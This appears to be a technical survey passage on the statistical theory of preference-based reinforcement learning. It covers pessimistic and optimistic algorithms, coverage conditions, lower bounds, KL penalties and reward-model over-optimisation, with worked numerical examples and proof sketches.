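Another natural choice is the average feature vector of the reference policy π_ref. Then w is zero for π_ref, so its coverage norm and the bound 2r·N(π_ref) are also zero. Xiong and colleagues point out that the learned policy is therefore at least as good as π_ref as long as the confidence set contains the truth, however poor the coverage of the data.

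### A worked example

Raters compare response A with response B 1,000 times, and A wins 700 times. They compare C with B once, and C wins. Each response has its own weight, and any two rewards can differ by at most 1.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of A's lead over B is log(700/300), or 0.847. C won its only comparison, so its estimated lead over B is 1, the largest value allowed. The greedy learner therefore picks C based on one label. That label is weak evidence, because a response 1 point worse than B would still beat B in a single comparison 27% of the time.

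For the pessimistic learner, let v be the features of B. With 1,001 comparisons in total, the coverage norm is √(1001/1000) for A and √1001 for C. If we set the lemma's unknown constant to one, take δ = 0.05 and omit the λ term, then r = 0.394.

| Response | Estimate relative to B | Coverage norm | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.847 | 1.0 | 0.394 | 0.453 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
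| C | 1.000 | 31.6 | 12.45 | −11.45 |

The pessimistic learner picks A. The closed form ignores the allowed range, so C's value falls far outside it. Imposing the range would raise that value to −1 or somewhat more, still well below A's.

A pessimistic learner could still pick C. C's estimate is 0.153 higher than A's and its penalty is 30.6·r higher, so the learner would pick C if r were below 0.005. More data on C would also help by shrinking its penalty, which is 12.45/√k for a response that raters compared k times with B and with nothing else. Even if C's estimate stayed at its ceiling of 1, C would need about 520 comparisons to overtake A.

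The guarantee also depends on the response used for comparison. Compared with A, the pessimistic choice loses at most 2 × 0.394, or 0.79. The bound for C is 24.9, which is uninformative because rewards differ by at most 1. If C is the best response, the learner misses it, and this dataset gives no reliable way to detect the mistake.

### Where the plain estimate fails

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues uses an example of this kind to prove that the greedy policy can fail no matter how large the dataset is. The example has one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

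| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Comparisons of responses 1 and 2 only help estimate the second weight, because the two responses' features differ only there. The estimate of the first weight depends on a single label, from comparing response 2 with response 3, so more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't improve it. Response 3's true reward is higher by 1, but the label still favors response 2 with probability σ(−1), about 0.27. When it does, the estimated first weight is positive, which makes response 1 look better than response 4 and response 2 look better than response 3. The greedy policy then picks response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least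 1.0 lower than that of response 4.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected suboptimality of the greedy policy is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, where the win counts are reliably close to their averages, but the claim also holds for smaller n. After a win for response 2, the limit on the length of the weight vector can force the first weight below zero only if response 1 wins more than 80% of its comparisons with response 2. The probability of this happening together with the one extra win that the calculation also requires is at most about 2%. The expected suboptimality is therefore above 0.25 for every n above 1, and it approaches 0.27 as n grows.

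On the same data, the pessimistic policy has suboptimality of at most C·log(1/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. With v = 0, which is also the feature vector of response 3, the coverage norm of response 4 is √(n/(n − 1)), close to 1. (The paper gives n/(n − 1), without the root, which doesn't affect the result.) The data cover response 4 well, even though it was never compared with anything, because its features equal the difference between those of responses 1 and 2. Responses 1 and 2 have norms of about √n, so their penalty of about r·√n stays constant as n grows, while the penalty for response 4 shrinks like 1/√n. A pessimistic learner first chooses response 3, which loses only 0.1, and switches to response 4 once the estimate of its small advantage exceeds r.

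*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason to finish with a pessimistic policy instead of a greedy one. But the greedy policy's failure depends on one direction having a fixed number of labels while the rest of the dataset grows. If raters had compared responses 2 and 3 eleven times instead of once, response 2 would win the majority only about 5% of the time. If the number of such comparisons grew in proportion to n, the bound r·N(π\*) + r·N(π_greedy) would fall as 1/√n, the same rate as for the pessimistic policy. The theorem concerns the worst dataset that satisfies single-policy coverage and doesn't establish how often real datasets resemble it.

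### A lower bound for every method

Could a cleverer method improve on pessimism under the same coverage condition? Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues limits how much. It considers all problems with linear rewards in which Σ_D is invertible and N(π\*) ≤ Λ, with v = 0. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n of at least order dΛ², there are features for which every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least a constant times

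Λ·√(d/n).

To prove it, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with d/3 equally likely prompts, each with three responses. At each prompt, response 2 beats response 3 by a small known amount, and response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2, by a gap Δ. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons at each prompt involve response 1. About (3n/d)·(2/Λ²) labels per prompt therefore help determine whether response 1 is better, and each carries information of order Δ². If Δ is about Λ·√(d/n), the total information at each prompt is a constant, so no method can reliably tell whether response 1 or response 2 is better. The learner chooses wrongly at a constant fraction of the prompts and loses Δ on each mistake.

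The upper bound for pessimistic MLE depends on Λ, d and n in the same way as the lower bound, and in this sense the method is optimal up to constants. However, to keep the weight vectors within length 1, the proof of the lower bound also assumes Δ < 1/(6d), which requires n of order d³Λ², far more than the theorem's stated condition. The upper bound also contains the factor 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The hard problems in the lower bound have nearly equal rewards, so they don't show whether this factor is necessary. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, warn that treating everything except ε as a constant can hide exponential terms, as it can here.

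### Reward over-optimisation

Zhu and colleagues connect the failure of the greedy policy to an effect that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

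The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed D·(α − β·D), where D is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at D = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Training the proxy on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

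As in Theorem 3.9, optimisation favours responses whose rewards are overestimated, but the settings differ. The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the winner, so the proxies' errors did not come from unlucky labels, unlike the greedy learner's error in the four-response example. The proxies were also smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to represent its scores, whereas the theorem assumes realisability.

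A calculation by Gao and colleagues supports the role of uneven errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a proxy score one point higher then raises the expected true reward by Var(reward)/(Var(reward) + Var(noise)) points, so this noise slows the gains but never reverses them. The observed fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as larger errors on responses far from the training data. A pessimistic learner would penalize those responses heavily.

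A recent result puts a ceiling on what any treatment of the data can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from a base policy that ignores rewards, the expected gain of any policy is at most

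s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound holds for every estimator, including pessimistic ones. With p = 1 and no limit imposed by K, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the upper bound only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation.

They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. In the linear class, by contrast, response 4 could be well covered without ever being compared. The good fit suggests that treating rewards as independent is a useful approximation for these models, at least over the range tested.

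### Adding the KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy within the region the training data cover. But the penalty depends only on the reference policy, not on how many comparisons support a response. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping in their experiments, because at a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than those trained without it. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

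Xiong and colleagues keep both the KL penalty in the objective and a separate penalty for uncertainty. Their offline algorithm fits the same maximum-likelihood estimate and then applies pessimism in one of two ways.

One way penalises the policy as a whole. The learner maximises

⟨θ̂, w_π⟩ − r·N(π) − (1/η)·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where w_π now averages features over the random responses of π as well as over prompts. This is the objective of Zhu and colleagues with the KL term added, and the earlier proof carries over with that term on both sides. The loss against any policy π is again at most 2r·N(π).

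The other way penalises each response. Let N(x,a) be the coverage norm of the single vector φ(x,a) − v. The learner uses the lowered reward

R_low(x,a) = ⟨θ̂, φ(x,a) − v⟩ − r·N(x,a)

and returns its Gibbs policy π̂. The proof splits the loss into three parts as before, with rewards measured relative to v:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[R − R_low] − (1/η)·E[KL(π ‖ π̂)] + E_π̂[R_low − R].

The middle term is the value of π minus that of π̂ when both are scored with R_low, by the formula for Gibbs policies. The last term is at most zero because R_low never exceeds the true reward when the confidence set contains θ₀. What remains is

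J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2r·E_π[N(x,a)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π ‖ π̂)].

Since r falls as 1/√n, both versions need on the order of 1/ε² comparisons when the data cover the best policy. Xiong and colleagues state the bounds with a sum over comparisons instead of the average in Σ_D, so the factor 1/√n appears in the coverage norm rather than in r. The rate is the same as without a KL penalty because the negative KL term does not improve the bound in this analysis. Wu and colleagues later showed that with the KL term, even the greedy policy can achieve a sample complexity of order 1/ε on fixed data.

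The worked example shows how the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty interact. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. The table shows the Gibbs policies for the plain estimates and for the pessimistic values.

| η | Plain estimate: A, B, C | Pessimistic: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34%, 31%, 35% | 44%, 42%, 13% |
| 1 | 39%, 17%, 45% | 61%, 39%, under 0.001% |
| 10 | 18%, under 0.01%, 82% | 99%, 1%, under 0.001% |

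With η = 0.1, the strong KL penalty keeps the plain policy close to the reference, so the dubious estimate for C has little effect. With η = 10, the plain policy gives C most of the time, and the uncertainty penalty makes a large difference.

Penalising the whole policy gives the tighter bound, because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. It also keeps the guarantee that the learned policy is no worse than π_ref. Penalising each response is easier to implement, since a developer can subtract the penalty from the reward and run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT's developers used.

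The choice of v matters in the per-response version. A feature that describes only the prompt, such as its length, has the same value for both responses and cancels in every comparison, so Σ_D is zero in its direction. The feature also cancels when the learner averages over prompts and takes v from the reference policy. But in the per-response version, a single v for all prompts leaves the feature in φ(x,a) − v for any prompt of unusual length. Every response to that prompt then gets a very large penalty, and the differences between the penalties become small, as with P and Q above. Using a separate v for each prompt avoids this, and the proof still works because subtracting v changes every policy's value by the same amount.

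### Computing the penalty for a neural network

The analysis takes the features φ as fixed, so the learner fits only the last layer of the reward model. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, Σ_D has about 17 million entries, which a computer can easily store and invert. But developers usually train the whole reward model, as in InstructGPT, so the features change during training and an ellipsoid around the last layer's weights no longer describes all the uncertainty. A matrix for all 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the reward isn't linear in those parameters.

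Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the data don't support. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) instead moves the labels towards the reward model's own predictions after each model update, so that rarely seen responses have little influence on the reward.

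Even with fixed features, a developer has to choose the size of the penalty. If C = 1, rewards differ by at most 5, and the model has the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the theoretical radius r is still about 1 after 93 million comparisons. A penalty of that size would outweigh most differences in the estimates. A smaller, tuned multiplier may work better in practice, but the confidence set then has no proven probability of containing the true reward, and the proof of Theorem 3.2 requires one.

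## Pessimism for general reward classes and for whole trajectories

The pessimistic method of the last section handles one response to one prompt, with rewards that are linear in known features. In a conversation with several turns, or in a robot's movements, each action also affects what the learner faces next. Theorists model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the learner goes through H steps. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is called a trajectory, and H is the horizon. A rater compares two complete trajectories and, under the Bradley-Terry model, prefers τ to τ′ with probability σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)), where R(τ) is the total reward of τ.

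With linear rewards, the analysis changes little when moving from single responses to trajectories. If each step earns ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, a trajectory earns ⟨θ, sum of its φ(s,a)⟩, so it can be treated as a single response whose features are that sum. Zhu and colleagues build Σ_D from differences between these sums. In their Theorem 1.4, the estimation error and the pessimistic policy's loss are again of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), given suitable coverage. The constant factor depends on the range of total rewards, which usually grows with H.

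### A confidence set built from the likelihood

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the linear reward with any class of reward functions on whole trajectories, including functions that are not sums over steps, such as a score for a finished text. The best action can then depend on all earlier steps, so the learner searches over policies that use the full history. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has four steps when the transition probabilities are known.

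1. Find the reward function R̂ in the class with the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every R in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that of R̂.
3. For each policy π, find the lowest value of E_π[R(τ)] − E_ref[R(τ)] over the reward functions kept. The second average is over trajectories from a fixed reference distribution.
4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

For a class of N functions, setting ζ = log(N/δ) keeps the truth in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from the earlier argument using Markov's inequality, because the likelihood ratio of any candidate to the truth has expected value 1. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the set keeps every function under which the labels are up to 20 million times less probable than under R̂. About 600 labels are enough, on average, to exclude a candidate that predicts 50% for pairs with a true win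 rate of 62%. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace N with a bracketing number, which is similar to a covering number.

The reference term has the same purpose as the vector v in the linear method: it cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

To state the guarantee, let e_R(τ,τ′) be the true reward difference between two trajectories minus the difference that R predicts. The coverage coefficient of a policy π, which the last section described in words, is

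C(π) = max over R of E[e_R(τ,τ′)] / √(E_D[e_R(τ,τ′)²]),

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from π and τ′ from the reference distribution. In the denominator, both come from the distribution of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the returned policy is below that of π by at most a constant times C(π)·√(log(N/δ)/(γ²n)). To come within ε of π, the learner therefore needs a number of comparisons of order

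C(π)²·log(N/δ)/(γ²ε²).

The factor C(π)² measures single-policy coverage. For linear rewards, a version of the coefficient computed on the observed pairs is at most the coverage norm from the last section, so the theorem recovers the earlier result up to logarithmic factors. As in the linear case, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, so Zhan and colleagues recommend taking the reference from one of the two distributions that produced the data.

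The logarithm and the factor 1/γ² have the same roles as in the earlier error bounds, but γ is now the slope of σ at the largest possible difference between two totals. With C(π)² = 20, the same million candidates and the unknown constant set to one, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 870,000 comparisons if totals lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between 0 and 5, reaching the same relative accuracy (ε = 0.5) takes about 30 million.

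Steps 3 and 4 are computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit the labels badly, then training a policy network and a reward network against each other, but their theorem covers only the exact problem. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents Model-based Conservative Planning as a tractable algorithm with a guarantee for general function classes.

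### Unknown transitions

Sometimes the learner doesn't know how actions change the state. A chatbot developer, for instance, can't compute how a user will reply. FREEHAND then also builds a confidence set for the transition probabilities at each step. It fits the probabilities by maximum likelihood to all 2n trajectories in the comparisons and keeps every candidate that fits nearly as well as the best one. It evaluates each policy under the worst combination of reward function and transition probabilities in the confidence sets.

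The bound on the loss gains a second term, of order

H·R_max·C_P·√(log(H·N_P/δ)/n),

where N_P is the size of the largest class of transition models. C_P compares the average error in the predicted next state, at the states and actions that π visits, with the root-mean-square error on the data. The factor H·R_max arises because a wrong prediction at any of the H steps can affect the whole total. There is no 1/γ, since the learner observes the next state directly. As *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the trajectories for this part need no preference labels.

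C_P concerns single steps, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because the data record each transition separately. They provide information about rewards only through comparisons of trajectory totals.

### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Two ratios describe how well a dataset represents a policy π:

- Trajectory-level coverage, C_tr, is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, between the probability of τ under π and its probability in the data.
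- Step-level coverage, C_st, is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often π is in state s and takes action a at step h and how often the data show this.

A smaller C(π) means better coverage. If the reference is the second of the two data distributions and C_tr refers to the first, then C(π) ≤ √C_tr. C(π) can be much smaller than this bound for a restricted reward class, but it reaches the bound in the worst case, when the class contains every function of the trajectory.

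The two ratios can differ enormously. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing at random at every step. For a policy that always takes the first action, C_st is 2, while C_tr is 2^H, or about a million for H = 20. (Zhan and colleagues also state an exponential gap, although the dataset in their proof makes C_tr infinite.)

In standard offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward after every step, step-level coverage can be enough. Zhan and colleagues prove that it can be insufficient when raters compare total rewards. Their construction reduces to two steps, one state and two actions, "up" and "down". Either "up" earns 1 at both steps and "down" earns 0, or the reverse.

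| Trajectory | Share of the data | Total if "up" earns 1 | Total if "down" earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| up, down | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| down, up | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| down, down | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so C_st is 2 for the best policy in either case. But both trajectories in the data have a total reward of 1 whichever action is good, so every label is a fair coin flip and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the learner goes up with probability p₁ at the first step and p₂ at the second. It loses 2 − p₁ − p₂ if "up" is good and p₁ + p₂ if "down" is good. These losses add up to 2, so in one of the cases it loses at least 1, half of the best possible total. A pessimistic learner repeats one of the observed trajectories, which guarantees a total of 1, and never finds the trajectory with a total of 2. If the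 learner saw a numerical reward after each step, a single trajectory would show which action is good.

Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues extends this to every horizon of at least 2 and every C above 1. On some problem with C_st ≤ C, every method has an expected loss of order min{C − 1, 1}, however large n is. The rewards in these problems are sums over steps, so assuming additive rewards does not remove this loss. Their Theorem 3 shows that with C_tr ≤ C, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order √((C − 1)/n) for large n. FREEHAND nearly matches this dependence on C_tr and n.

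Labels on single actions would remove the ambiguity in the example. Zhan and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that raters judge an action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. Their method picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, without pessimism. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. If the best action is always better than the others by a fixed gap, the method needs only on the order of 1/ε comparisons. With labels on single actions, the slope constant depends on the largest advantage of one action over another, which can be far smaller than the range of total rewards. However, the assumption about raters is demanding because they must foresee the consequences of each action.

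### When step-level coverage is enough

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a guarantee for comparisons of whole trajectories that depends on C_st and not on C_tr. The algorithm fits a reward for each step and a critic, a function that estimates the total reward still to come. In each round it looks for a reward and a critic that fit the labels and agree with each other, but rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

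The result rests on four main assumptions. A trajectory's total reward is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, and the reward class contains the true step rewards. All trajectories come independently from one Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. The class of critics contains, at least approximately, the value function of every candidate policy. This class is also nearly complete, meaning that adding any candidate reward to the expected future value under any critic gives another function close to the class. FREEHAND needs neither condition on critics, but it needs a class of transition models if the transitions are unknown.

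The Markov assumption allows the following inequality. For any function g of state and action,

(E_π[Σ_h g(s_h,a_h)])² ≤ H·C_st·E_D[(Σ_h g(s_h,a_h))²].

Let g be the error in the estimated step reward. The average error in the total reward under π is at most √(H·C_st) times the root-mean-square error in the total on the data. In Jiang and Xie's example with H = 20, this factor is 6.3, while √C_tr is 1,024. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie gave the first inequality of this kind in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), and Yuan and colleagues later improved it.

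The inequality fails on the two-step dataset. If g is 1 for "up" and −1 for "down", the errors cancel in both observed trajectories, so the right side is zero, but the left side is 4 for "up, up". No Markov policy could have produced these data, because the second action is always the opposite of the first and the state never changes. A Markov policy that chose at random would produce all four trajectories equally often. One pair in eight would then compare "up, up" with "down, down", and the better trajectory would win 88% of the time.

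If the constants of the comparison model are fixed, the method that relies on steps alone needs on the order of H⁴·C_st/ε² comparisons. With H = 20, C_st = 2 and ε = 2, which is a tenth of the largest total, this gives 80,000 comparisons before constants and logarithms. The fixed constants describe how informative comparisons are when totals range from 0 to H, so the number of comparisons can grow faster with the horizon than H⁴.

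Ren and Xie also study numerical labels that give a noisy total reward for each trajectory. They prove a lower bound of H⁴/ε² for this setting, even with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε², so they attribute the extra factor of H to seeing only the total. For comparisons, they prove an upper bound with the same leading dependence on H.

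The additive form also matters. Suppose a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the goal is to maximise the chance of success. If one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and the actions in the data are chosen at random, about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the failures provide very little information. Ren and Xie prove that some problems of this kind require on the order of 2^H labelled trajectories even though C_st is at most 2.

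### Why the two results are compatible

The two results make different assumptions about the data. Zhan and colleagues allow an arbitrary distribution of trajectories and show that step-level coverage then guarantees nothing better than a constant loss. Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy generated the data, which excludes the hard dataset. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* concludes from Zhan and colleagues' lower bound that trajectory-level coverage is essential in offline learning from preferences, but this is too broad for data from a single Markov policy.

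Pooling data from several sources can break the Markov assumption. One policy might always go up and then down, and another down and then up. Both are Markov because their choices depend only on the step and the state, but an equal mixture of their trajectories is the two-step dataset. A developer who pools logs from different policies therefore can't assume that the step-level guarantee applies.

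Adding the history to the state restores the Markov property but makes coverage worse. In the two-step example, the state at the second step would record the first action, and the data would never contain "up" in the state that follows "up", so C_st would be infinite too. A language model's state already includes the history if each token counts as an action, because the state is the whole text so far. At the last token, the state and action together are the entire response, so C_st equals C_tr. Step-level coverage is the weaker requirement only where different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches one position by several routes.

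## Optimistic choice of which responses to compare

A pessimistic learner fails when its fixed dataset lacks the comparisons it needs, but a learner that chooses its own comparisons can collect them. An optimistic learner tries the response with the highest upper confidence bound, and it needs another rule to choose the response to compare it with.

### Why the second response matters

If the learner compares a response with itself, the label is a fair coin flip and the feature difference is zero, so the learner gains no information from the round. It gains almost none when it draws both responses from a policy that has concentrated on one response. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives two small examples of the harm from choosing the comparison response badly.

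In the first example, a prompt has three responses. A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and the reference policy gives each equally often. The learner uses VPO, a method that adds optimism to the training loss and draws both responses from its current policy. VPO measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline policy, which here gives A most of the time. With probability 4/9, the first comparison does not include A. The learner then has no data on how much better B and C might be than A, so optimism favours B and C. It keeps comparing them with each other, which gives it no information about A. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the learner loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round ½·exp(ηR_max). For ηR_max = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

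Drawing the second response from a fixed policy such as π_ref can fail to fix the problem. In the second example, the reference almost always gives a response with reward 0, and the two alternatives have rewards R_max and R_max − 2. If R_max = 10, the poor response beats the best one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000, so thousands of labels will look the same whichever alternative is better. Comparing the two alternatives directly would quickly show which is better, because the better one wins 88% of the time. If the reference gives the two good responses rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with R_max.

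Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner. For a bandit with A responses and no KL penalty, their regret bound is of order (A^(3/2)·R_max^(3/2) + A²·R_max)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. With the penalty and a further assumption linking the reference policy to human preferences, the bound grows as T^((1+η)/(1+2η)). The exponent is 2/3 for η = 1 and approaches 1/2 as the penalty weakens.

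### Comparing the most uncertain pair of candidates

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) presents an earlier algorithm that chooses both sides of the comparison by their uncertainty. The comparisons are between whole trajectories, whose scores are linear in known features but need not be sums over steps. The paper first assumes known transition probabilities, so the learner can compute the average features φ(π) of any policy.

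Let u_s be the feature difference of the pair in round s, and let

V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} u_s u_sᵀ.

Unlike Σ_D this is a sum, so it grows with every comparison. The uncertainty of a pair of policies is

U(π,π′) = √(wᵀV_t⁻¹w), where w = φ(π) − φ(π′).

With high probability, the estimated lead of π over π′ is off by at most β·U(π,π′), where β, the confidence radius on this scale, is of order √(d·log T)/γ. Pacchiano and colleagues take β from a result on logistic bandits that holds in all rounds at once, even though each pair depends on earlier labels. Each round has four steps.

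1. Fit the weights θ̂ to all labels so far.
2. Keep a policy π as a candidate if its estimated lead over every other policy π′, plus β·U(π,π′), is at least zero.
3. Among the candidates, choose the two policies with the largest U.
4. Run both, obtain a label for the two trajectories and update V_t.

Step 2 is optimistic because it drops a policy only when the policy trails some rival by more than the margin for that pair. In the earlier chain of comparisons, the margins were 0.13 for A against B, 0.39 for B against C and 0.42 for A against C. Suppose A leads B by an estimated 0.3 and C leads B by an estimated 0.1. B drops out because it trails A by more than 0.13, but C stays because it trails A by only 0.2, which is less than 0.42. The learner now compares A with C, which raters had never compared. More labels for A against B would make the estimates more accurate but wouldn't help find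 the best response.

Both policies act in every round, so Pacchiano and colleagues define regret using the average of the two policies' losses. With known transitions, regret is of order (d/γ)·√T up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states and actions. This dependence on d and T is nearly optimal, since known lower bounds for linear bandits are of order d√T. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, regret still grows as √T, but the bound gains terms that increase with the number of states and actions.

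### Where the √T comes from

If the confidence bounds hold, the best policy π\* is always a candidate, because its true lead over any other policy is at least zero and the estimated lead is off by at most β·U.

Now let π be either of the two policies that the learner runs. Since π survived step 2 against π\*, the estimated lead of π\* over π is at most β·U(π\*,π). The true lead exceeds the estimate by at most the same amount. The learner could also have paired π with π\*, but it chose the pair with the largest uncertainty, which we can call U_t. Therefore

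loss of π ≤ 2β·U(π\*,π) ≤ 2β·U_t.

As in the bandit with numerical rewards, the loss is at most twice the margin of the learner's choice, so we only need to sum U_t over T rounds.

The √(dT) rate appears in a simple case where the learner compares each of d pairs T/d times and each pair is informative about a different direction. After k comparisons of a pair, its uncertainty is about 1/√k. Summing this over k from 1 to T/d gives about 2√(T/d) per pair, or about 2√(dT) over all d pairs.

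The general proof uses the determinant of V_t. Adding u_t u_tᵀ to the matrix multiplies its determinant by 1 + U_t², so

Σ_t log(1 + U_t²) = log det V_{T+1} − log det V_1.

If feature differences have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of V_{T+1} add up to at most dλ + T. Their product is largest when they are all equal, so the right-hand side is at most d·log(1 + T/(dλ)). With λ ≥ 1 no U_t exceeds 1, and then U_t² ≤ 2·log(1 + U_t²). Together these give

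Σ_t U_t² ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/(dλ)).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. So

Σ_t U_t ≤ √(2dT·log(1 + T/(dλ))),

which is of order √(dT·log T). This is the elliptical potential argument. Multiplying by 2β, with β of order √(d·log T)/γ, gives regret of order (d/γ)·√T·log T.

With d = 10 and λ = 1, the uncertainties add up to at most 1,176 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.12 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 15,200, or about 0.015 per round.

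The learner picks policies by their average features, but each label compares two sampled trajectories, whose features differ from those averages. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore track one matrix for the averages and another for the samples. They prove that the first is at most twice the second plus a term of order d·log T, and this extra term increases the radius by only order √(d·log T).

If the online learner outputs one of its policies at random, its regret bound implies a sample complexity of order d²/(γ²ε²). Pessimistic MLE needs on the order of d·N(π\*)²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, so choosing which responses to compare replaces the coverage factor N(π\*)² with a second factor of d. N(π\*)² can be smaller than d if the dataset is very good, but it can be infinite if the dataset is bad, whereas the online learner's factor is d regardless of the data it starts with.

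### One policy that exploits and one that explores

Xiong and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective and give the two policies being compared different roles. The first, the main agent, is the Gibbs policy for the current estimate, with no bonus. The second, which they call the enhancer, is meant to make the labels informative, so they can choose it freely if only the main agent's loss counts.

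The enhancer maximises the uncertainty U(π,π¹) relative to the main agent π¹, subject to

(1/η)·E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π¹(·|x))] ≤ β·U(π,π¹).

The left side measures how far the enhancer moves away from the main agent, and the right side how much it can learn by doing so. The form of the constraint comes from the loss of the main agent. Because π¹ is the Gibbs policy for the estimate,

J(π\*) − J(π¹) = e − (1/η)·E[KL(π\*(·|x) ‖ π¹(·|x))],

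where e, the true lead of π\* over π¹ in expected reward minus the estimated one, is at most β·U(π\*,π¹). The loss cannot be negative, so the KL term cannot exceed e, and π\* satisfies the constraint. The enhancer is at least as uncertain relative to π¹ as π\* is. The main agent's loss is therefore at most β times the uncertainty of the compared pair, and the potential argument again gives regret of order (d/γ)·√T, up to logarithms. The enhancer's own losses have a bound of the same order, because the constraint keeps it close enough to the main agent. As in the offline analysis, the negative KL term does not improve the rate.

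Updating after every label is impractical when people do the labelling, so the main theorem concerns batches. The learner keeps both policies fixed for m prompts, collects m labels and then updates. Xiong and colleagues set m = d/(γ²ε²), which reduces the confidence radius to order ε if V_t averages over each batch. It is then enough for the uncertainty of the policy pair to be at most a constant in one batch. By the potential argument, this happens within about d·log d batches, so the total number of comparisons is of order d²/(γ²ε²) up to logarithms. The theorem guarantees that one of the main agent's policies is good, but not necessarily the last, so the algorithm selects the best with a validation set.

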